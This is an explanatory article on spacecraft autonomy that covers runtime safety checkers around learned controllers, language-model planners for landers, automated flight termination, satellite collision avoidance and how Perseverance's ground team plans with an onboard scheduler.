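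Ubotica, which makes image-analysis systems for satellites, is working on similar decisions. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reported the company's scheduling demonstration in November. Its CogniSAT-6 satellite had already carried out the Dynamic Targeting test in July 2025. According to Ubotica's *Missions*, the satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground 500 km ahead, analysed the image and turned back in time to photograph the targets it had selected. Ubotica says this took less than 90 seconds with no person involved. A satellite in low orbit covers 500 km of ground in a little over a minute, so a person on Earth would have had almost no time to intervene.

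The company claims that CogniSAT-6 can search an 800 km² scene for ships in about 90 seconds and send a 200-byte message in place of a 3-gigabyte file. It also advertises "90%+ detection", but that rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. A wrong choice of target wastes a picture, much as a bad schedule did on EO-1. But if the satellite sends only the message, nobody can check the image for ships that the network missed.

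### A small checker for a large model

If engineers can't verify a learned component, they can put a smaller, verifiable program between it and the hardware. *GURU* (2026) traces this idea to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a decision module lets a high-performance component run but switches control to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the limits of its safe range.

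Checkers handle unsafe commands in several ways. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. In AFRL's research programme, described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025), the checker passes safe commands and modifies unsafe ones, while a human operator supervises without approving each action.

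This design is attractive because the safety argument rests on the checker, so engineers could retrain or replace the network without redoing the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when this is true, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions it requires. A new network may take the spacecraft into situations, or expose sensor errors, that never arose when engineers tested the checker with the old one.

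*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes the most detailed spacecraft design of this kind. A small language model with 360 million parameters translates an operator's instruction into PDDL+, a formal language for planning problems. Another program screens the result against constraints, and a learned controller carries it out and adapts to faults. A shield limits all three with nine rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must remain true over time. For example, a rule might forbid the craft from spinning faster than a set rate. Shojaei used a model checker, Kind 2, to prove that the shield's predictions are sound, meaning roughly that it won't predict safety where its own model implies a violation.

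Shojaei tested the design only in simulation. The learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that made an actuator push in the wrong direction. It recovered from 94.4% of faults that made an actuator push too strongly or too weakly, compared with 55% for the best conventional adaptive controller. An ordinary controller that did not account for faults recovered from none. All these faults were within the range the network had trained on. Outside that range, a retrained version recovered from only 57% to 67%, and it performed worse when trained on four times as much data from inside the range. Training on a wider variety of faults helped.

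The shield could also stop a controller before it had time to recover from a fault. One version latched, meaning that once triggered, it kept the craft in a safe hold. A controller that adapts to a fault needs time to infer what has changed, and the craft may move badly until it does, which can trigger the shield.

Shojaei's remedy is a deadline based on earlier recoveries. Suppose engineers simulate 99 recoveries, sort them from fastest to slowest, and find that the 95th takes 40 seconds (the numbers are invented). If the next fault comes from the same range of conditions, the controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering within 40 seconds, so the shield can wait that long before taking over. With such a deadline, the controller remained "94.5% autonomous", and the shield still caught the cases in which the controller failed to recover. The 95% figure doesn't apply to unfamiliar kinds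 of fault, which the controller also handled worst.

### What the checker lets through

A command can obey every safety rule and still be wrong. If an operator asks for a picture of one asteroid, a language model could produce a smooth turn towards another without breaking any of the spacecraft's safety limits. Shojaei restricted a language model's output to a fixed grammar, which guarantees that every command is well formed. But on instructions phrased in new ways, the model chose the right action only 51% of the time and got the whole translation right only 38% of the time. More varied training raised the share of fully correct translations to 48%.

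*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same weakness in simulated cars. A shield around a learned driving program reduced immediate risk but did not detect commands that were wrong for the journey. The paper proposes another check on whether a command suits the mission. But someone must then describe the mission well enough for a program to check commands against it, which is some of the work that a learned model was supposed to avoid.

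False beliefs are harder to deal with. If Schiaparelli had carried a checker with the rule "never release the parachute above the planned altitude", the checker would have approved the release, because the software had calculated an altitude below the ground. DART's collision-avoidance system failed in much the same way because it used the same navigation data as the rest of the craft. Proving that a checker's rules are consistent with a model of the spacecraft does not show that the checker has trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene or enough time to do so. *Towards Safe World Models* argues that designers have to establish these separately.

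The checker also needs a safe fallback. InnoCube can drift, but a lander close to the ground needs a backup controller that can land it. That backup would need nearly as much testing as a conventional lander's software, which would remove much of the saving from using a learned controller.

Checkers can still be useful despite these limitations, because listing what a spacecraft must never do is much easier than writing down what it should do in every situation. InnoCube's simple limits were enough for a satellite mission with little at stake. But people have to write the list and may leave something out.

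### A language model in a lander

A lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, would have limited battery power, and radiation would gradually damage it. It might be able to communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit, and signals would take more than half an hour each way. Waiting in safe mode would use up a large part of the mission. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) presents a control system for such a lander that uses language models for some decisions and older methods for the rest.

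The lander's main job is to choose a spot, dig up a sample and put it into an instrument. A vision program divides a picture of the surface into regions. A language model that can interpret images then judges which regions are scientifically interesting and where to sample. Dividing the picture narrows the model's task, which is sensible because Touma and colleagues cite evidence that such models have poor spatial reasoning. A lighter language model reasons about the lander's telemetry.

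The language models control the arm indirectly, through an executive that runs the sampling sequence. The executive is a state machine, a program that steps through a fixed set of conditions and actions. MONSID, a model-based diagnosis system, detects faults and isolates their source, as Livingstone did. The executive chooses a recovery, which can range from simply retrying to recalibrating a damaged arm. Operators can follow the decisions through a display called the Explanation Engine and intervene when necessary.

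Touma and colleagues unfairly contrast their system with the "hard-coded, predetermined logic" of all earlier missions. Remote Agent made its own plans in 1999, and their own system keeps a good deal of hand-built logic. The division of work is still reasonable, because engineers can model how the arm's joints should behave, but nobody knows what the ground on Europa will look like up close.

The system was tested on a robotic arm and lander mock-up at JPL, with faults introduced during sampling. The tests put a language model inside a working control loop, unlike the Perseverance drives. But the experimenters chose the faults, and a mock-up on Earth can only approximate Europa's surface.

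*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) more directly compares a language-model style of planner with procedures that people write in advance. Its system fixes the permitted classes of action and the rules for what counts as evidence, and a foundation model (a large, general-purpose trained model) decides how to respond within those limits. The prewritten procedures completed none of seven missions with unexpected problems or successive faults. Each time, the robot stopped and requested a new procedure.

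In one case the robot's arm missed a reset button. One of the written procedures, even after engineers revised it, repeated exactly the same press. The foundation model changed where the robot parked, or stowed the arm, before trying again.

Engineers could fix most of the procedures once they knew what had gone wrong. One revised set completed four of six missions after 39 minutes of engineering work, and another completed all six after 224 minutes. A robot on the Moon could often wait four hours for a new procedure, but the Europa lander might be out of contact for longer than that before anyone on Earth learned it needed one.

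## The case for and against leaving operational decisions to software

A lander on Europa would have to repair itself because help from Earth could come too late. Supporters of autonomy make the same case for a much wider range of decisions. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some decisions cannot wait for people on the ground.
2. Software can make those decisions at an acceptable risk.
3. The alternatives, which are to wait or to plan with wide margins, cost more than the software's mistakes would.

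If all this is true, mission teams should let software make the decisions that meet every condition. The dispute is mostly about how many decisions do.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A mission's design sometimes creates the urgency. If NASA had given DART a way to receive commands, the craft could have stopped at a safe distance while controllers checked its position.

The delay in commanding a satellite in geosynchronous orbit comes mainly from people, who have to notice a threat and agree on a response. The orbit is about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly an eighth of a second to travel between the satellite and the ground. This weakens an example in The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, in which an American early-warning satellite in that orbit has "mere seconds" to dodge an approaching craft. The article attributes the problem to a "massive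 light-time delay" to the command centre.

Ground controllers cannot intervene in time to help a spacecraft braking behind Saturn or a lander two minutes above the Martian surface. Closer to Earth, the number of decisions can also keep people from responding in time. Halliwell's *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations* says that a mid-sized constellation can face dozens of close-approach warnings a day. Any one warning could probably wait an hour for a person's attention, but a growing queue could not.

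### How much risk, and compared with what

The University of York's *Improving the utilisation of satellites for data capture* points out that nobody can test a space system in a fully representative environment before launch. Teams must rely on simulators connected to real hardware, and ruling out a rare failure takes many trials. If software fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 2,995. A team therefore needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Remote Agent's deadlock got through ground testing for this reason.

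Supporters reply that software should be compared with human operators, who also make mistakes. JPL's Steve Chien makes this point about EO-1 in Scientific American's *How NASA's Search for ET Relies on Advanced AI*. The software issued about three million commands and acquired more than 60,000 observations, and Chien, who helped develop it, says it ran the satellite more reliably than people had. Most of its possible errors would have lost only a picture, so the record is good evidence for delegating decisions of that kind, but little evidence for delegating decisions that could destroy a spacecraft.

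### What waiting costs

Suppose a rover loses one sol each time it waits for instructions, and it has 1,000 useful sols left. If a wrong decision would waste one sol, the software can be wrong fairly often and still save time overall. If a wrong decision would wreck the rover, delegating the decision is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that mistake by less than 1 in 1,000. Perseverance's planner mostly makes decisions where a mistake would waste time rather than wreck the rover.

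For satellite companies, the main cost of keeping people in charge is wages. SatNews (2026) quotes a plan to go from "50-plus operators down to five". Government clients dismissed the idea that so few people could manage so many satellites when the satellite company Eutelsat pitched it to them, although Eutelsat had been doing it for three years.

The clients may have been thinking of days when many satellites need help at once. Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit* quotes an engineer, Cunio, who suggests sizing the team for the moment when the most satellites need attention at short notice. If one satellite in 1,000 needs help on an ordinary day but one in 20 can need it during a solar storm, the team has to be 50 times larger than an ordinary day requires. Most of the saving then depends on software that can also handle the storm.

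### The argument for keeping people in charge

Opponents of delegation have an argument of their own:

1. The software's model of the world is incomplete.
2. Nobody can exhaustively test behaviour that depends on events.
3. An error may be irreversible before anyone sees it.
4. Operators who no longer make decisions lose practice, and responsibility for the decisions blurs.

They conclude that people should keep the final say.

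Models do leave things out, as the split fuel line and HAKUTO-R's crater rim showed, but people had made both omissions. People also have the advantage that they can replace a bad model when they discover it. Ono and colleagues describe how NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft found the asteroid Bennu much rockier than expected. The team judged its planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental method that used camera images. It had nearly two years between arrival and touchdown to make the change. Ono and colleagues want future spacecraft to do more of this adapting themselves, because engineers can't fully specify a craft's behaviour for a world nobody has visited. Whether a surprise favours human or software control therefore depends on how long the spacecraft can wait for a response.

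A team cannot test every possible course of events, but it can check each decision in flight. Advanced Space tried this on CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft sent to the Moon. A neural network designed a manoeuvre on board, and a separate program, Safety Check, validated it. A software failure during an earlier attempt provided an unplanned test of the error handling. A program like Safety Check can still approve a bad command if its information is wrong. A team can reduce the risk further by giving the software very few actions to choose from.

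The strongest argument against leaving decisions to software is that some errors can't be undone. But waiting can also have irreversible results. A spacecraft that waits for approval when it should be braking into orbit flies past the planet and doesn't come back. The relevant comparison is therefore between the worst result of acting wrongly and the worst result of acting late.

### Bainbridge's ironies

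*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of what automation does to operators and draws mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

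People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when something unusual happens and the job calls for more skill than normal. The first generation of monitors can rely on what they learned doing the work by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

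Bainbridge recommended simulators as a remedy, but she also recognized that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so operators need general strategies as well as drills.

This supports the opponents' premise but undermines their conclusion. A person who has the final say but lacks regular practice, and who has seconds to approve what a computer worked out from more data than anyone could read, isn't contributing much judgement. Spacecraft teams have one advantage over pilots, which is that after most faults, safe mode gives them hours or days to call in specialists and study the data. Bainbridge's problem is most serious when the software hands over control during a landing or an engine burn.

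### Who is responsible

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. A state is liable for a collision in orbit only if the collision was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for. Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* describes a "near-total erosion" of the concept of fault when software makes the decision. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) treats who authorised the software to decide, and within what limits, as a separate question from who is liable afterwards.

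Somebody chose the software, set its thresholds and approved its use, and any of those people could have been negligent, so "near-total erosion" is an overstatement. Negligence would be hard for the victim to prove, since the operator holds most of the records, but fault in orbit was hard to establish long before software made the decisions. When a working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, no state brought a claim under the Liability Convention. Requiring operators to record who approved which rules before the software may use them would settle most of the question of authority and make liability easier to determine.

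### Destroying a rocket that strays

Software already makes at least one decision that directly affects public safety, which is whether to end the flight of a rocket that veers off course. Such a rocket could come down on a town, so launch vehicles carry a means of stopping it, often explosive charges that split the tanks. For decades a safety officer watched radar and telemetry and sent any destruct command by radio. In February 2017 SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 with an autonomous flight termination system in charge instead, and hundreds of launches have used such systems since.

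A typical system has two units with their own satellite-navigation receivers and motion sensors, separate from the rocket's guidance. The software repeatedly calculates the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. It compares this point with map boundaries that safety officials approved before launch. Other rules require the rocket to pass through certain "gates" or limit how long it may keep flying if the units lose track of it. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system ends the flight.

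A simplified calculation, which ignores the air and the Earth's curvature, shows how fast the impact point can move. Take a rocket 40 km up and climbing at 800 metres per second. If its engines stop, it reaches the ground after:

fall time = (800 + √(800² + 2 × 9.8 × 40,000)) / 9.8 ≈ 203 seconds

Suppose the engines accelerate the vehicle sideways at 20 metres per second squared. Each second of thrust adds 20 metres per second of sideways speed, which moves the impact point by about 4 km. If the nearest boundary is 20 km away, the system has about five seconds to act before the impact point reaches it.

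Safety officers did make decisions that fast, but they depended on a link to the ground. Before the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, in May 2017, a contractor misconfigured the ground equipment that processed the tracking data. Officials lost reliable position data and ended the flight four minutes after launch, when the rocket was 224 km up and working normally. They correctly applied their rules to bad information, as HAKUTO-R's software later did.

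The best-known failure of an autonomous system came on the first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket, in April 2023. After the rocket lost altitude and tumbled, the software issued the destruct command and the detonators fired, but the vehicle held together for about 40 seconds more. The software appears to have made the right decision, but the charges were too weak to destroy the rocket promptly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. In January 2025 SpaceX lost contact with another Starship, and the onboard system destroyed it without input from the ground. Debris fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands and airliners had to divert, so destroying a rocket can affect other people even when the decision is correct.

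Under the FAA's Part 450 licensing rules, introduced in 2021, the expected number of public casualties from a launch may not exceed 1 in 10,000. Where a plausible failure could cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, the termination system needs a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating that directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is not feasible with rockets, so engineers combine component tests with analysis. This checking can be slow. While certifying a version of the termination software for its Wallops range in Virginia, NASA found errors that contributed to the delay of Rocket Lab's first launch there until January 2023.

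### Moving a satellite out of the way

Collision avoidance has far more decisions and much smaller stakes in each. Military and commercial trackers predict close approaches days ahead and estimate how uncertain the two objects' positions are. A simple formula for the probability of a collision, when the uncertainty is the same in every direction, is:

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. With R at 10 metres, d at 500 metres and σ at 200 metres, the collision probability P is about 1 in 18,000. If better tracking reduced σ to 50 metres, P would be effectively zero. Many avoidance manoeuvres are therefore prompted by poor data rather than a real threat.

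Satellites in SpaceX's Starlink broadband constellation receive these predictions and plan their own manoeuvres, usually small burns that change the orbit. They can also turn edge-on to present a smaller target. Operators have traditionally moved a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX uses a threshold of about 3 in 10 million. The probability in the example above is high enough for a Starlink satellite to move but below the traditional threshold.

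A large fleet needs the lower threshold because small risks add up. An operator that ignored 300,000 approaches a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision, could expect three collisions a year. SpaceX reported 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the six months to May 2025, or nearly 800 a day, and the total for 2025 was about 300,000. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports the approval of Starmind, a planned SpaceX system of another million satellites. At Starlink's 2025 rate of roughly 35 manoeuvres per satellite, a million satellites would average about one manoeuvre every second, too many for any team of people to approve individually, and crowding would push the rate higher.

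Two incidents involving Starlink satellites show where the weak points are. In September 2019 the European Space Agency had to move its Aeolus satellite to avoid a possible collision with a Starlink satellite. The estimated risk had risen above 1 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the update from the person on call. More automation would probably have helped. In December 2025 a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said that nobody had shared the new satellite's trajectory beforehand, and software can't avoid an object missing from its data.

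Automated manoeuvres also make a satellite's path harder for other operators to predict. China complained to the United Nations in 2021 that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, one of which was manoeuvring continuously in a way its controllers could not anticipate. During the solar storm of May 2024, thousands of satellites corrected their orbits at nearly the same time, many of them automatically, and predictions of close approaches became unreliable. Two satellites that try to avoid each other independently can also move in the same direction. NASA and SpaceX dealt with this in 2021 by agreeing that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would normally stay put.

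The FCC's 2022 licence for the second generation of Starlink satellites requires SpaceX to report every six months on close approaches, manoeuvres and failures, and to stop launching if its failed satellites accumulate a combined 100 years in orbit. These conditions let the FCC judge the fleet's record, but they are much looser than the FAA's. The FCC doesn't approve individual manoeuvres, and no official approves the avoidance rules the way safety officials approve a rocket's boundaries.

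### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, claims that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft will complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). As recently as March 2025, Stahl (2025) wrote in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active space mission relied on human control.

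*Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, Футуро's Ukrainian translation of Wall's article, reports that Autonomy-1 is to fly in Earth orbit early in 2027, on the first launch of a new rocket from Stoke Space. AstroForge's control system, Solo, will run on top of the company's existing deterministic flight software and will also operate a NASA-developed instrument for studying the Sun's influence. The spacecraft will send telemetry and scientific data to Earth, but AstroForge does not plan to send anything back. Matt Gialich, the chief executive, says this is because the company wants many spacecraft across the Solar System, and controlling each by hand would be difficult and expensive.

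Solo is due to run first on DeepSpace-2, in shadow mode like the US Air Force's safeguards. According to Aerospace America, the 200 kg craft will swing around the Moon and spend three to nine months travelling to an asteroid.

AstroForge's record so far is poor. It could not start the processing experiment on its first satellite, in 2023, and it lost its second, Odin, in 2025 after communication problems. Before Odin's launch, Gialich said he had told his staff that "if you're not scared when we launch, we went too slow", according to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*. The loss of Odin is, if anything, an argument for Solo, since a spacecraft that can't receive commands from Earth has to operate on its own. A company that mainly endangers its own hardware can also reasonably accept risks that a space agency would reject.

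But a spacecraft in Earth orbit does not need to operate without commands, and neither did DART, so the flight is a test of the software rather than a case where delegation is necessary. A sensible test would keep a working receiver on board and leave it unused. International radio rules also support keeping the receiver, since they require that operators be able to stop a satellite's transmissions by command.

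### Investors and sceptics

Halliwell, a partner at an investment firm and former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, makes the broader commercial case. About 16,000 active satellites are in orbit, and he wrote in August 2026 that up to 70,000 more could join them in the next five years. He describes software that plans and in some cases carries out avoidance manoeuvres without a person's approval, and networks that constantly reroute their own traffic. He also cites NASA's Starling project, in which small satellites share data and divide up their work. Faleti (2026), in *EraDrive Cleared to Test Autonomous Spacecraft Manoeuvring Software on NASA’s Starling Mission*, reports that EraDrive has permission to test its manoeuvring software on those satellites.

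Space.com significantly revised Halliwell's article on 7 August. In the revised version, operators would still set the rules, review anomalies and step in when something looked wrong, which is less radical than handing satellites over to AI. Halliwell's firm invests in space companies, but his argument from numbers is sound for routine decisions. It is less convincing for anomalies, because the people he expects to step in are the monitors Bainbridge describes.

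The opposing view appears in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Tremper, 2026), a July 2026 Science News article about whether AI could keep human travellers safe. *Space tech* (Camp, 2026) summarises the concern as AI's difficulty with unprecedented events, which are common in space and can be fatal. On this view, software should do the heavy computation, but human experts on the ground should make the final decisions.

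For a crew on a long voyage, that is a reasonable default, since there may be no second chance, but it is too strict as a rule for all spaceflight. EO-1 and Perseverance can both miss a picture without much harm, although Camp calls space operations a "zero-tolerance environment". A lander will touch down or crash before experts on the ground hear from it, so they can't be the ultimate decision makers and can only decide beforehand what the software may do. Claims about what AI is not yet intelligent enough to do may soon be outdated, but irreversible errors will remain a problem however capable the software becomes.

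### What makes delegation easier to justify

The two decisions that software already makes have several features in common, although neither has all of them:

| Feature | Destroying a rocket | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | Seconds | Usually hours or days, but hundreds of decisions a day |
| Reversible action | No | Mostly, at the cost of some propellant |
| Safe fallback | Ending the flight protects people below | Staying on course is nearly always safe |
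| Few permitted actions | End the flight or let it continue | A small burn or a turn |
| Sensors that can contradict one another | Satellite navigation and motion sensors in two units | Several trackers and the satellite's own position data |

If a deadline is too short for any person to respond, the alternative to software is doing nothing, and even mediocre software may be better than that. When there is time to ask people, the software has to be about as good as they are, or much cheaper.

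An error does less harm if it can be reversed or if the spacecraft has a safe fallback. A satellite that moves unnecessarily can move back. Destroying a rocket in flight can't be reversed, but leaving that decision to software is still justified because the alternative may be just as final and could kill people. A fallback has to remain safe until help arrives, as safe mode does in cruise but not during a landing.

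When software is permitted only a few actions, engineers have less to test and officials can approve the rules in advance, which also makes responsibility clearer. The number of permitted actions is the main difference between a flight termination system and Solo, which is meant to coordinate a whole spacecraft.

Independent sensors are the best protection against software acting on a wrong estimate of the spacecraft's state, but DART's collision-avoidance system had none. The software also needs a sound way to respond when sensors disagree, which HAKUTO-R's lacked. Flight termination is easier to automate because the system can end the flight after going too long without trustworthy data. A lander has no equally simple fallback, so landing remains one of the hardest decisions to delegate to software, even though the deadline makes delegation unavoidable.

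## What ground teams still decide

*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes onboard autonomy as moving some command authority from the ground to the spacecraft. With a fixed sequence, the ground team sends a list of commands and checks that they ran. If the spacecraft has an onboard planner, the team instead sends goals, priorities and limits, then has to reconstruct what the spacecraft did and why.

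### Four levels of autonomy

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) is the current European standard for making uncrewed spacecraft easy and safe to operate. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations. The standard defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. It names no spacecraft, but earlier missions fit its definitions fairly well:

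| Level | What the spacecraft does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows commands from the ground in real time, with a few stored commands for safety | An Earth satellite in close contact with its operators |
| E2 | Runs a schedule of commands that people prepared | Cassini at Saturn |
| E3 | Adapts to events as they happen | Perseverance picking a rock to examine after a drive |
| E4 | Makes new plans to meet its goals | EO-1 deciding to photograph an eruption again |

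Castano, Vaquero and colleagues write in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that operators can practically "joystick" some Earth satellites. At the other extreme, Cassini's team planned the trajectory ten years before the main mission, drafted the commands two years before the mission, and began revising each sequence about 20 weeks before it ran.

Perseverance's planner falls between E3 and E4. It makes new schedules on board, but only from activities that people have chosen. A spacecraft can also change level. Perseverance, for example, goes back to E2 when a safe mode or a software update forces its team to send fixed sequences.

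A higher autonomy level doesn't necessarily mean more risk. EO-1 could waste a picture at E4, while an error in an orbiter's engine sequence could make it miss its planet even at E2.

### A planning day with Perseverance

Perseverance's scientists and engineers, who work in North America and Europe, edit each plan together in a web tool called COCPIT. They use it to set each activity's time window and other conditions.

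*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three activities. The rover may observe its surroundings between 11:30 and 13:30. These observations should take 53 minutes and require a warm mast and camera. The drive has to follow them and may not overlap a radio pass. The rover has to take pictures of the new location after the drive.

Instrument teams can narrow a window to a single start time when an observation depends on timing (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview*). The team also decides which activities are optional and how late a drive may continue. According to Waldram, the team is not allowed to plan a drive that would take the battery below 40%, and the drive's commands can stop the rover if the charge falls too low.

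The rover's software accepts more complicated conditions than COCPIT offers. JPL left some of these conditions out because the team has only a few hours to plan, and extra options would give planners more to consider.

A ground program called Copilot then predicts a schedule, using the same underlying algorithms as the rover. It adds some restrictions automatically, such as keeping incompatible activities out of radio passes. If an activity doesn't fit, a tool called Crosscheck shows why, so the team can change the plan before sending it.

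Next, the team runs the plan file through SSim, a simulator built from the rover's flight software. SSim starts from the rover's latest telemetry, makes a schedule and simulates the day, rescheduling as it goes. The result can differ from what happens on Mars because SSim has to use predicted temperatures, battery charge and durations.

JPL originally meant to simulate a "multiverse" of possible days and remove the bad ones. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team now simulates only the most likely day and deals with problems when they occur. This works because the team's restrictions rule out most alternatives. For example, it never sends a plan that would let the rover choose between driving and drilling. But a single simulation can't show how often a less likely day would make the rover miss an activity, so the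 team also relies on the rover's fault protection.

People review the simulator's output and check the plan against the flight rules before they send it. When Perseverance landed, software could check only about 60 of the roughly 800 rules, and people checked most of the others by hand. The team then approves a plan file, knowing that the rover may follow a different schedule from the simulated one. By March 2025, the whole process took less than six hours on average for a one-sol plan.

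The next day, telemetry shows when each activity ran and what the planner had scheduled for the rest of the sol. A program called AutoRML makes a copy of the team's plan with the actual times in place of the predicted ones. Engineers use this copy to check the rover's power use and to start the next simulation. They didn't need a copy when the rover ran fixed sequences, because the original plan was a good enough record.

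Some of the news is welcome. In one case, the team learned that the rover had filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time to see them.

### Training and lost margin

The mission prepared its staff before the planner took over in October 2023. From April to September, teams practised writing plans in tabletop exercises. In July, more than 150 people attended "flight school", a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. In August, the operations team held a full rehearsal, which was unusual for a mission already on Mars, and had to do it on days off.

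The mission also created a temporary job, the OBP Chair, for someone who understood the onboard planner and could explain its behaviour during planning and analysis. After about six months, other engineers took over the work.

Connell and colleagues say that reaching agreement and earning trust were often harder than developing the software. Experienced operators expected the planner to choose start times that saved heat or let the rover sleep longer. The trainers taught them that nine times out of ten the planner would start an activity as early as they had allowed. JPL also discussed in advance when to return to fixed sequences, such as after a run of planning shifts that lasted eight hours or more, or after any strange behaviour in the rover's heating.

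The old margins wasted time, but they also absorbed delays. Suppose a rover must start taking pictures by 13:30, and the planner forecasts that the cameras will be warm at 13:25. If heating takes ten minutes longer than forecast, the rover misses the deadline and skips the pictures, whereas a 15-minute margin would have absorbed the delay.

Hazelrig and colleagues list this kind of "nuisance dropped activity" among the lessons from the planner's early use. Adding more heating to every activity would have wasted energy, and fixing each plan by hand was tedious. JPL therefore automated a remedy in the ground tools. For a vulnerable activity, the tools add a dummy activity as a "shock absorber", which makes the rover wake and start heating earlier.

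Workarounds in the planner's temperature model reduced some margins, occasionally to less than zero, and the operators writing the plan couldn't always see this.

### A rehearsal for Neptune

A spacecraft flying past Neptune's moon Triton might have to choose its own activities as well as schedule them, because a plume could erupt and disappear before anyone on Earth saw it. JPL spent two years studying how people would operate such a spacecraft on an imaginary tour of Neptune and Triton. The study's eight scenarios included a storm that appears while the craft is mapping Neptune and a camera that resets halfway through mapping Triton.

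In the proposed system, scientists define a campaign, which consists of goals, priorities and a measure of progress. A campaign might require pictures of ten plumes, with each plume counting for 10% of progress. Goals can be conditional. For example, the craft might watch one spot on Triton and take more pictures only if its software detects a plume. Teams on current missions settle many of these priorities in discussion and never write them down, but onboard software needs them stated explicitly.

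The team also describes what is uncertain, such as how long an observation will take or how likely a camera is to fail. A program simulates the flyby many times, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time, and groups similar results. Operators can then see how likely each group is, which groups nearly use up the power or storage, and how a new goal would change the chances of meeting the existing ones. If they don't like the range of outcomes, they change the goals and run the simulations again.

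Castano and colleagues tried this with six people at JPL over three days. Two were from the study's own team and four worked on flight projects. A facilitator operated mock-ups of the tools for them.

The exercise began with an unexpected plume in data from the previous flyby. The participants had to plan a second look, although it conflicted with their existing plan and the plume might have stopped by then. They learned from the next batch of data that the craft had photographed the plume but missed the more important of its two older targets because of a camera reset. The researchers included the reset to test whether people would still trust the software.

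The participants generally completed their tasks, but they negotiated differently. Because they could include every observation, the scientists argued about how to rank them instead of which to leave out, as they would on an ordinary mission. When one scientist made room for a new observation, the chance of completing their original one fell from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that the original had been compromised, even though it would probably still happen.

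The most detailed predictions, based on 10,000 simulated outcomes, came late in the process. They showed a 2% chance of getting all three observations. One scientist pointed out that a real team might already have spent a month arguing on the assumption that this was impossible. Castano and colleagues decided to provide better predictions earlier.

Some scientists also objected that the percentages came from models of places that nobody understands well. This is a serious problem for a first visit, when a figure such as 70% may mostly reflect a guess about how often plumes erupt. The figures should become more useful after a few flybys.

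In an exercise covering several flybys, Castano and colleagues found that operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions confidently. However, some of those confident interpretations could have been wrong. For a stronger test, researchers could hide faults in the exercise and count how many the operators find.

### Explaining a decision from little data

With a fixed sequence, operators can usually predict one outcome and compare it with the telemetry. A planner can produce many acceptable outcomes. In *Operations for Autonomy*, Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023) therefore suggest replacing "nominal" with "in family", which roughly means that a result resembles acceptable simulated outcomes. Operators select the simulations closest to what the craft did and look for differences.

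A planner can also hide a fault by working around it. If a battery weakens, the planner may drop a few low-priority activities, and the rest of the day will look normal. Engineers therefore have to check the battery as well as the list of completed activities.

One of the study's tools explains a choice by showing each task's priority, the order in which the planner placed the tasks, and the times when the constraints allowed each one. An operator might find that the craft collected magnetic readings instead of some plume pictures because its image storage was full. Rossi and colleagues found that people in different jobs mean different things when they ask why. A scientist may want to know which goal took priority, for example, while a power engineer may want the battery reading that the planner used.

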